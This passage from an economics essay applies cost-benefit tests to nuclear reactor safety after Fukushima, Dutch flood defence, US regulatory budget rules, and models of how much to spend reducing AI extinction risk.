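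Emission cuts are also very uneven, which a consistent cost-benefit analysis would not recommend. Hänsel and colleagues point out that Germany's petrol taxes amount to more than $400 per tonne of carbon dioxide, although governments introduced such taxes largely for other reasons. The researchers blame low carbon prices elsewhere on industry lobbying, fear of foreign competition, the belief that carbon taxes hurt the poor, and dislike of higher prices. France dropped a planned fuel tax increase in 2018 after weeks of protests. Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025, even though it returned most of the money to households.

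## Nuclear safety and flood defence under a binding cost test

Most governments were free to ignore the economists' carbon price, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually has to find that the benefit justifies the cost before it orders new safety equipment for an already licensed reactor. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, it applied this rule to several proposals and published its calculations, which are some of the most direct evidence on whether a cost test blocks protection.

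### The rule for existing reactors

The NRC calls such additions backfits. Satorius (2014), in *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses*, explained the rule to the commissioners who run the agency. A backfit must substantially increase public safety or security, and the increase must justify the cost. No statute requires this test, which the commissioners imposed on themselves. They can avoid it by deciding that the public needs a measure for "adequate protection", in which case the NRC is not allowed to consider the cost.

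Some of the most important decisions after Fukushima involved no cost test, because the NRC treated the measures as necessary for adequate protection. In March 2012, it ordered reactor owners to prepare for a long loss of power and required reliable vents at 31 boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima.

The containment is the sealed structure around a reactor. In an accident, steam and hydrogen can build up inside until it bursts. A vent can prevent this by letting them out. But if the fuel has already melted, the vent also releases radioactive material. A filter would trap most of it.

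### The calculation for filters

*Evaluation of Options*, a 2012 NRC staff analysis, compared two further improvements. Vents strong enough to work during a meltdown would cost about $2m per reactor. Adding filters would bring the cost to about $15m, plus $1.1m for upkeep.

The staff assumed a serious accident about once in 50,000 years at each reactor. They estimated the radiation dose to everyone within 50 miles, measured in person-rem (one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person). Averaged over all years, including those without accidents, a filtered vent would prevent 8.2 person-rem a year. The staff valued each at $2,000. At a 3% discount rate, $1 a year over the remaining 25 years of an average licence is worth $17.60 today, so the health benefit was

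8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6 = about $290,000.

They valued the other benefits in a similar way.

| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Filtered vent |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property outside the plant | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property at the plant | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $0.8m | $1.3m |
| Total cost | $2.0m | $16.1m |

Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel (2017), in *Nuclear safety regulation in the post-Fukushima era*, criticised the NRC for using unrealistic inputs and giving too little weight to the contamination of large areas of land. They are partly right, but some inputs mattered far more than others. The NRC derived its figure of $2,000 per person-rem in the 1990s from a value of about $3m for a statistical life. Using the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2m would raise this to roughly $10,000,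 but the filter's total benefit would still be only about $2.6m.

The frequency and severity of accidents made a much larger difference. The NRC staff also tried an accident rate ten times higher, and separately modelled a very large release causing $33bn of damage. The last two rows below combine the staff's figures and assume that every accident is that severe.

| Assumptions | Benefit of a filtered vent | Against a cost of $16.1m |
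|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $1.3m | Fails |
| $4,000 per person-rem | $1.6m | Fails |
| Accidents ten times as frequent | $13.4m | Fails |
| Both of these changes | $16.5m | Passes |
| Very large releases | about $14.9m | Fails |
| Very large releases and $4,000 per person-rem | about $17.7m | Passes |

An accident rate ten times higher is plausible. Five reactor cores had melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one every 3,000. That record overstates the risk to American reactors, because Chernobyl had a very different design and a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns. But the staff's best estimate was nearly 17 times lower than the rate in that record, and few of the risk studies available to them covered external events such as earthquakes.

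The pessimistic figures matter even to someone who thinks they are probably wrong. If accidents were ten times as frequent and the releases very large, a filter would be worth about $149m. An official who gave that combination a 10% chance, and the best estimate a 90% chance, would calculate an average benefit of $16.1m, which is about what the filter costs. Weitzman's homeowner averaged the estimates of two advisers in the same way.

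The 50-mile limit also lowers the estimated benefit, because the staff did not count doses or property losses beyond it. Given their best estimate of the accident rate, a filter would have to prevent about $46bn of harm per accident to justify its cost. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, decontamination and waste storage after Fukushima at ¥13.5tn, or roughly $40bn for each melted reactor. A filter could not have prevented all of that cost, because much of the radioactive material escaped without passing through a vent.

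### Why the commissioners refused

The NRC staff recommended filters anyway. They argued that the value of an extra barrier could not be quantified when so much about severe accidents was uncertain, and that operators would be more willing to open a vent early if the release were filtered. Their slides showed that 38 of 44 boiling-water reactors abroad had filters or a commitment to install them.

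In March 2013, the commissioners ordered the stronger vents but not the filters. They told the staff to work on a rule for reducing releases and to consider both filters and alternatives, according to a letter to Congress from the NRC's chairwoman, Macfarlane (2013). An expert advisory committee had suggested that existing equipment might reduce releases nearly as well as filters. Water sprays, for example, remove radioactive particles from the air inside the containment.

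Allison Macfarlane was the only commissioner to support an immediate order for filters, according to *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*, an account by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. A visit to the deserted villages around Fukushima had influenced her, according to a news report in SEJ's *NRC Votes Upgrades Some Reactor Vents*.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question*, another commissioner, Kristine Svinicki, had argued in 2012 that so many things would have to go wrong before a filter was useful that it would never happen at an American reactor. The group replied that the same things would have to go wrong before anyone needed a vent, and she had voted for vents. The reply was a little unfair to the 2012 order, because those vents were meant to help prevent a meltdown. It applies much better to the stronger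 vents of 2013, whose added strength matters only once the fuel has melted.

The 2013 decision also shows that the numerical test was not strictly binding. The staff's best estimate put the benefits of the stronger vents at 38% of their cost, and those of the filters at 8%. The commissioners ordered the vents but not the filters, which suggests they would tolerate some shortfall but not one that large. They also asked the staff for a separate paper on when arguments without numbers should count.

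Two years later the staff changed their minds. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, gave several reasons. A more detailed study had found a lower chance of a meltdown after a long power failure. Owners were also planning to pump water into the containment during an accident, which would prevent many of the failures that a filter could not help with. This plan reduced the value of adding a filter, just as one safeguard reduced the value of another in the case of Shulman and Thornley's monitoring network.

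The filters also failed the requirement for a substantial increase in safety. The NRC judges this partly by the risk to a person living near the plant. That person's chance of dying of cancer because of the reactor should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying of cancer from all other causes. The staff found that the risk was already less than a tenth of that limit.

This screen is much harder to defend than the cost comparison, because individual risks stay low if everyone leaves in time, even when a whole district becomes uninhabitable. The staff acknowledged that filters would reduce the area of contaminated land and the number of people kept from their homes, but these benefits did not help the filters meet the limit on individual risk. Lyman and his colleagues are right that such a screen can miss much of the harm from a nuclear accident.

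In August 2015, the commissioners ended work on the rule and refused to publish the draft analysis for comment (McCree, 2015, *Eighth 6-Month Status Update on Response to Lessons Learned*). The vote was 3–1, according to Senator Edward Markey's office (2015).

### Spent fuel

American reactor owners keep used fuel in deep pools of water, and the fuel is often packed much more tightly than the original designs intended. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could overheat and catch fire. Owners can move fuel into dry casks after it has cooled for about five years, and critics wanted the NRC to make them do so sooner.

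In May 2014, the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 4–1 against expediting the transfer of spent nuclear fuel to dry casks. *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks* (Dillon, 2014) reports that most of them agreed the added safety did not match the extreme cost. Their formal decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2014), ended further general study of the question.

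People disagreed about which way the analysis erred. In a vote recorded in the NRC's *Response Sheet*, a commissioner complained that the staff had cut the study short and examined only one limited way of moving the fuel. A review letter in the NRC files argued instead that cautious assumptions had exaggerated both the frequency of damage and the benefits of moving the fuel.

Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel considered this the most dangerous of the NRC's refusals. By their account, moving the fuel would cost about $50m per pool and prevent about 99% of the release from a fire. The NRC estimated average damage at $125bn, counting only damage within 50 miles. The critics cited modelling that put the average closer to $2tn. Over the same 25 years and at the same 3% discount rate used for the filters, moving the fuel breaks even if the yearly chance of a fire is 1 in 44,000 using the NRC's damage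 estimate, or 1 in 700,000 using the critics' figure.

The larger loss therefore makes the expected benefit of the transfer 16 times greater, but the transfer may still fail the cost test. An NRC study of a severe earthquake at one plant put the chance of a release at about 1 in 10 million a year or less. At that frequency, the transfer fails the test even if a fire would cost $2tn. However, the study did not cover sabotage, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is.

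### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, had a warning three years before the accident. In 2002, a Japanese government panel had concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep fault zone off the country's east coast. The panel put the chance of such an earthquake over 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary used the panel's work to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the plant's defences were designed for a wave of 5.7 metres.

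Engineers told Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive at TEPCO, that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. In July 2008, Muto decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the method behind the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. TEPCO built no seawall in the meantime, and it did not give the regulator the estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

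A full test would probably have favoured protection. Suppose the wall cost ¥50bn, a nuclear disaster would cost ¥10tn, and there was a 6% chance over 30 years of an earthquake that had a one-in-five chance of causing that disaster. The expected loss is ¥120bn, or about ¥79bn after discounting at 3%. But a company can't lose more than it owns, as Wiener pointed out about laboratories. If TEPCO's owners stood to lose ¥3tn, their expected loss would have been ¥36bn before discounting, less than the cost of the wall.

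There is no good evidence that TEPCO made such a calculation. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the company and its regulators, and found that TEPCO had resisted new safety rules that might interrupt its operations or weaken its position in lawsuits. TEPCO admitted later that year that it had feared stronger precautions would alarm the public and lead to demands for a shutdown. The cost of the wall may have mattered less to TEPCO than the possibility that building it would suggest the plant was unsafe.

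Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the executives were to blame. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about ¥13tn, finding that watertight doors and similar measures could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned this ruling in June 2025 because it did not think the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to oblige them to stop the reactors. In a separate criminal case, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another executive in March 2025. These rulings concern legal duty and don't settle whether protection was worth buying, since a 6% chance may be too uncertain to make an executive liable but still far too high to ignore.

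The Supreme Court had also ruled in 2022 that the Japanese government was not liable, partly because the tsunami was so much larger than estimated that a wall designed for the estimate would probably not have stopped it. Cheaper measures might have helped more. Before 2011, the owner of the Tokai nuclear plant, further down the coast, had raised the wall around its seawater pumps in response to a new local tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished when the tsunami arrived, but most of the pumps kept running and the reactor cooled safely.

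### How high to build a dike

In the Netherlands, a cost test has supported very expensive protection. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,836 people there, the government's Delta Committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. His 1956 article *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* balances the cost of building dikes against the expected loss from floods.

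In a simplified version, raising a dike by X metres costs k per metre. The yearly chance of a flood is p before the work and falls by a constant proportion with each extra metre, at a rate α. A flood costs V, and the discount rate is r. The total cost is then

kX + (pV/r) × e^(−αX).

Suppose the yearly chance of a flood is 1 in 100, a flood costs $20bn, each metre of added height costs $200m and makes floods ten times rarer (so α is 2.3), and the discount rate is 4%.

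| Height added | Building cost | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | $5,000m | $5,000m |
| 1 metre | $200m | $500m | $700m |
| 1.76 metres | $352m | $87m | $439m |
| 2 metres | $400m | $50m | $450m |
| 3 metres | $600m | $5m | $605m |

The best height is 1.76 metres, where the last centimetre costs as much as the flood losses it prevents. The remaining chance of a flood is r × k/(α × V), or about 1 in 5,800 a year.

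Errors in the inputs have a limited effect on the best dike height. If the true cost of a flood were $40bn, the best dike would be only 30 centimetres higher. Halving the discount rate has the same effect, and a tenfold error in the original chance of a flood changes the best height by one metre. Dutch officials could disagree about all these figures and still agree to build a substantial dike.

They also had to go far beyond the historical record, which held only some decades of reliable storm-tide measurements. Van Dantzig's method gave an optimal flood probability for the heart of Holland of about 1 in 125,000 a year. The Delta Committee set the design standard at a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, partly because a well-built dike would not fail as soon as the water reached that level. A cost test can therefore justify protection against an event that nobody has seen, provided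 officials are willing to extrapolate.

Carel Eijgenraam and colleagues improved van Dantzig's method in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (2014). They allowed for economic growth, which raises the loss from a flood over time, and worked out when to strengthen each dike as well as by how much. In 2008, a second Delta Committee recommended making standards at least ten times stricter everywhere, at a cost of about €11.5bn. Eijgenraam and colleagues found that stricter standards were efficient in only three regions. Their plan kept most of the benefit and saved about €7.8bn.

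The government accepted these results as a basis for new standards, which became law in 2017. The yearly flood probability they allow ranges from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000, depending on the stretch of dike, and is 1 in a million beside the Borssele nuclear power station. The law also aims to keep the yearly risk of drowning at or below 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind the main dikes, even where the economic calculation would allow a higher risk. Regional water boards, which levy their own taxes, share the cost with the national government, so flood defence competes with schools and hospitals for only part of its money.

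### Rules for all American agencies

The White House guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, is more flexible than the NRC's rule. The 2003 version tells agencies to describe important benefits that they can't express in money, so that officials can weigh them against the rest, and recommends break-even analysis for such cases. Satorius cited it in 2014 to defend the staff's use of qualitative arguments. As an independent agency, the NRC did not have to send its rules to the White House for review until President Trump ordered it to in February 2025.

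The 2023 revision was more favourable to protection against slow or worldwide dangers, but it would have made little difference to the filters. Its lower discount rate, 2% instead of 3%, raises their benefit only from $1.3m to $1.5m.

President Trump's Executive Order 14192, of 31 January 2025, restored the 2003 text and introduced a much cruder test. An agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the White House caps the total cost of each agency's new rules, net of savings from repeals. For 2025, the net total across all agencies had to be well below zero. The order exempts rules on defence, national security and immigration, and the White House budget director can exempt others. Both the order and the 2003 text remain in force in late 2026.

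The limit applies only to costs, regardless of benefits. Suppose a new safety rule would cost $100m a year and prevent $1bn of harm. It passes a cost-benefit analysis, but the agency must still find at least $100m of savings elsewhere. If it repeals rules that cost $100m and prevent $1.5bn of harm, the public is $500m a year worse off, although the total cost of regulation hasn't changed. If the agency can't find anything to repeal, the public loses the new rule's net benefit of $900m a year.

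Supporters argue that agencies underestimate costs, rarely review old rules, and need a budget for the money they make others spend. A budget can force an agency to look for outdated rules, but the agency should still consider what each rule achieves for the money, as a household on a tight budget would.

Britain tried a similar policy in the 2010s, which eventually required departments to remove £3 of regulatory costs for every £1 they added. In 2017, a fire spread through the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the responsible department had been so focused on deregulation that it ignored or delayed even matters of life and death. The inquiry also blamed dishonest manufacturers and incompetent building work, so the policy was one of several causes.

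### Why the outcomes differed

The Dutch method sets a dike's height, which builders can raise by half a metre to allow for uncertainty. The NRC had to decide whether or not to require a filter, so it could not make a similarly small adjustment. It could have come closer to the Dutch approach by requiring filters only at the reactors with the most people and property nearby. Its staff considered standards that would vary with location, but noted that these would need a separate risk study for each plant.

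The value of the homes and farmland a dike protects is central to the flood defence calculation. The NRC, by contrast, counted property in its cost comparison but not in its limit on individual risk, where counting it would have helped the filters most. Even without that limit, the filters would have failed the cost comparison on the staff's best estimate. They would have passed it only if the staff had assumed a higher accident rate or larger releases, or had used an average that gave substantial weight to both.

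Under a cost cap, no estimate of the danger can change the result. Critics can challenge a decision under Circular A-4 or the NRC's rule with evidence that accidents are more likely or more harmful than officials assumed. Under the cap, rules that cost the same use up the same allowance no matter how much harm they prevent, unless the White House grants an exemption.

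## How much protection the test recommends against AI risk

A cost-benefit analysis of protection against AI has to start from somebody's judgement of the danger, because there is no equivalent of the decades of storm-tide measurements that Dutch engineers could extrapolate from. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction within about ten years. He calculated that a purely self-interested population should spend 15.8% of GDP a year to reduce that risk, roughly five times the share that the United States spends on defence.

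### How Jones's model works

The model represents everyone by one typical person, who divides income between consumption and protection and faces a single risk of extinction at the end of the ten years. Survivors live out a normal life. The baseline gives no weight to future generations, and spending on protection does not change when AI arrives.

The person should keep buying protection until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if spent on consumption. Jones writes the condition as

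s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income that goes on protection. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the risk is the chance of extinction that remains. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million, divided by yearly American consumption of $56,000 a person, comes to about 180 years. With an effectiveness of only 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the person should spend just under 2% of income.

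The full version replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. It assumes that half of the 1% risk cannot be removed. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the rest, lowering the total to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains. Jones sets relative risk aversion, η, at 2. He also lowers the value of a life to about 120 years of consumption, mainly because a typical 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives.

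| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
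| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Making spending more effective can reduce the total spent. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, people would spend less than in the baseline and still be safer.

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the starting risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with a recommendation of zero fell to 13%.

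The test recommends spending nothing when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones approximates this condition by multiplying the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of eliminating all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the product is below 1, people should spend nothing. In the baseline it is 3, so some spending would be worthwhile unless the starting risk were less than a third of its baseline value, or 0.33%. The exact curve puts this threshold at about 0.24%, because the first dollars achieve somewhat more than the approximation assumes.

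### A problem with the units

The baseline result conflicts with one of the figures used to explain it. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of the removable risk, but eliminating all of that risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. By these figures, the spending costs more than it is worth.

The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of consumption, so it overvalues a life by a factor of ten. With consistent units, the product in the zero-spending condition falls from 3 to 0.3. The baseline recommendation and most of the simulated ones become zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4%.

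A calculation in dollars confirms this. One per cent of American GDP is about $310bn. On the model's curve, spending that much lowers a 1% risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which saves about 12,000 American lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth about $120bn, well below the $310bn cost.

With consistent units, the model makes the same large recommendations, but for larger risks. A 5% risk justifies the 8.3% of GDP listed above for a 0.5% risk, and a 10% risk justifies the baseline 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those answers should still favor very large spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also lists much lower estimates, including 0.38% from a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually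 good forecasting records. At that level the corrected model recommends spending nothing. Neither the survey nor the superforecasters' estimate is specific to the next ten years, so both probably overstate the ten-year risk that the model uses.

In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said that even a 1% probability would justify economically large action. That could still be true if the benefits extend beyond one country. If the danger is worldwide, the same $310bn saves about 280,000 lives at $1.1 million each, slightly less than the $1.3 million that Glennerster and colleagues used as a worldwide value of a life in their work on pandemics.

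### How far money reduces the risk

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input, because no data support it. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and varies this share from 0% to 99% in the simulations. With a starting risk of 5% and consistent units, the recommended spending is 8.3% of GDP a year if the share is 50%, and zero if it is 20%.

The recommended spending also depends on the shape of the curve. On this curve the hundredth billion dollars achieves almost as much as the first, but real safety work probably includes some cheap measures that do a lot of good and many expensive ones that do little. Suppose $30bn a year for ten years would remove a tenth of a 1% risk, and no further spending would help. The programme would cost $300bn and save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4tn. It would be well worth funding, but a country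 that spent 15.8% of GDP would waste nearly all of the money. Shulman and Thornley assume something closer to this for their package against several catastrophes, since it removes roughly ten times as much risk as the curve would predict for the same money.

In slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), from a later talk on the model, Jones considers it straightforward to justify spending a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100bn. Spending that much in one year would be worthwhile if it reduced each American's chance of being killed by AI by 1 in 34,000. This break-even figure doesn't depend on any assumed curve, so it is easier to defend than 15.8%.

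### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also argues by analogy with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If the danger from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. By the same ratio, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years.

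The analogy has weaknesses. People gave up much of the 4% voluntarily because they feared infection, so it doesn't show what a government would pay for a safety programme. They also knew that staying at home would make them safer, whereas nobody knows how much a billion dollars of AI research would reduce the risk. Jones concedes there is little reason to think the 4% was the right amount. A large response to a frightening event, such as American counterterrorism after 2001, is weak evidence that the response was good value.

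An earlier paper by Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow is more useful because it calculates what people should have been willing to pay to avoid the pandemic: 28% of GDP, assuming a death rate of 0.44%. But that is the value of removing the danger completely, and the hard question about AI is how much of the danger spending can remove.

### When protection means giving up some of AI's benefits

All these calculations assume that people get AI's benefits whichever protection is chosen. But the surest protection would be to delay advanced AI or never build it, and the test would then have to count the lost benefits against it.

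Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, summarised in the slides, examines this cost. Suppose AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. A risk of up to 33% is worth accepting if η is 1, but the limit falls to 2% or less if η is 2 or 3.

The difference comes from how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. When η is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling, so people who are already comfortable gain little from even unlimited wealth.

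People should accept much more risk from AI if it would also lengthen their lives. If AI would also cut death rates in half, people with an η of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%. Someone who may die of cancer anyway has good reason to accept some risk from AI in exchange for a lower risk from cancer, as long as their total risk of death falls.

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity whether to develop AI that can do every kind of work. Success would raise growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, but would not lengthen anyone's life. With η at 1.5 and future well-being discounted at 3% a year, the planner accepts a one-off risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If the AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would develop it only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

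This limit is so low largely because of how the model values life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and set well-being at that minimum to zero. The limits they publish imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would make sense if they had entered yearly consumption in dollars and set the minimum at $1 a year. With η at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. Spreading the $10 million value of a life over 40 years instead makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. The last column below uses this lower value with the same formula and the same growth and discount rates.

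| Risk aversion (η) | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With the usual value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

Greater risk aversion still lowers the limit, but by much less. There is a case for valuing humanity's survival above the sum of individual lives. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a species has reason to be more cautious than its members, since it can replace individuals who die but can't recover from extinction. But an analyst who takes this view should choose the higher value openly, because it determines the answer.

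They also calculate what people would give up to make AI safe. With η at 1, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because the people making it live in an economy that grows by 30% a year, so their consumption would return to today's level in about seven years and keep growing. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what anyone should pay out of an ordinary income.

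### Longer lives and the value of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats longer life as the main benefit. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for warning about human extinction, but here he compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligent medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if

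(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33%.

Discounting weakens the argument, since most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year, the limit drops from 97% to about 44%. Diminishing returns lower it less, from 97% to about 93%. That figure assumes a curvature of about 0.26, which Bostrom takes from health research on how people value extra years of life. For consumption, economists often use 1.5 or 2. A planner who expects AI to bring only wealth will therefore be much more cautious than one who expects it to bring centuries of healthy life.

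There is also the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, but everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in each year of waiting. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. At that point, another year of waiting would remove about 2 percentage points of risk from AI, but about 2% of people would lose the chance of a long life by dying first. The formula gives the following delays.

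| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow safety progress usually gives people little reason to wait, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

Many of these delays are probably too short, even for someone who shares Bostrom's values. He notes that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, but the model assumes that 2.5% die every year from the start. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged, so most of their deaths will come later. With a death rate close to the actual one, people who face a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about a decade instead of eight months.

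A more detailed version lets the speed of safety progress change over time. Bostrom expects researchers to make the fastest progress just after a dangerous system exists, when they can first study it directly. Under many assumptions, the best plan is then to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying the system widely. Developers could also run tests during the pause, launching sooner if the system kept passing and later if it failed.

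This plan depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed, and on companies stopping just when they have the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom also describes how a pause could backfire. It might shift work to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. If better chips and methods accumulated in the meantime, AI might advance more abruptly once the pause ended. A full test would have to count these dangers as costs of protection.

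### Whose interests count

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers this reasoning reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive and mostly ignores what they want apart from long and pleasant lives. He suspects that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doesn't insist on unanimity, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

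Bostrom has replied to similar criticism from others. He thinks that counting only existing people may be one part of a better view and is worth working out separately, but he doesn't claim that it is right. He adds that governments usually count even fewer people, because they care relatively little about foreigners and hardly at all about people who might live thousands of years from now. This describes governments fairly, but it doesn't show that they are right to count so few people.

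Bostrom argues that people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, because grandparents might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might want to hurry for the sake of their elders. Many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died, and his argument includes nothing that offsets this preference.

Counting future people can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there will be 200 future people for each person now alive, and each will live for 70 years whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. That adds up to 14,000 future years of life for each living person. If those years count as much as the years of people now alive, the highest acceptable risk from building superintelligence now, rather than never, falls from 97% to about 9%. With 2,000 future people for each person now alive, it falls to about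 1%.

Other critics point out that superintelligence isn't the only possible way to extend lives. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. Critics also worry about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The calculation leaves out these outcomes, and including them would lower the acceptable risk, possibly by a lot.

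### Paying in computing power

Companies can also make AI safer by moving computing power from other uses to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the cost of this move by the services that customers lose. In the starting case, an AI company uses 50% of its computing power to develop more capable models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. It takes 18 months to develop AI that outperforms the best human experts.

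Taking computing power for safety research from customers leaves the schedule of capability advances unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also prolongs exposure to the risky models already in use and makes customers wait longer for better ones. Gan finds that the better source depends on the share of computing power customers would get once development ends. If they would get more than 63.5%, finishing early is valuable to them, and the computing power for extra safety work should come from their current services. If they would get less, it is better to slow capability research.

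Suppose a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company takes the computing power from customers and does much of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe, which here means a permanent loss of human control over AI, falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The 75% and 25% are inputs based on people's judgements of the risk, and the 51% and 14% follow from assumptions about how well safety research works. That effectiveness matters most, and Gan, like Jones, has to assume it. Gan makes clear that none of these figures is an estimate of the real danger.

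A rough calculation suggests that the purchase could be worthwhile even if the assumed effectiveness is far too high. If customers' services were worth $1tn a year, the lost services would cost about $175bn. If a loss of control killed everyone, reducing its probability by even a thousandth of the assumed fall from 25% to 14% would save about 37,000 American lives on average, worth $370bn. This figure would be lower if a loss of control didn't kill everyone, but it also leaves out lives saved in other countries.

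The advice about where to find the computing power is more robust, because it stays the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%. It also depends partly on figures that a regulator can look up. Gan reports that at least 73% of one leading AI company's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. Gan estimates that once capability research takes more than about 64% of such spending, slowing it is the cheaper choice, even if customers could use all the computing power this freed. Regulators would still have trouble telling capability research from safety research, since work on safety can also make models more capable.

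### Measurements that would narrow the range

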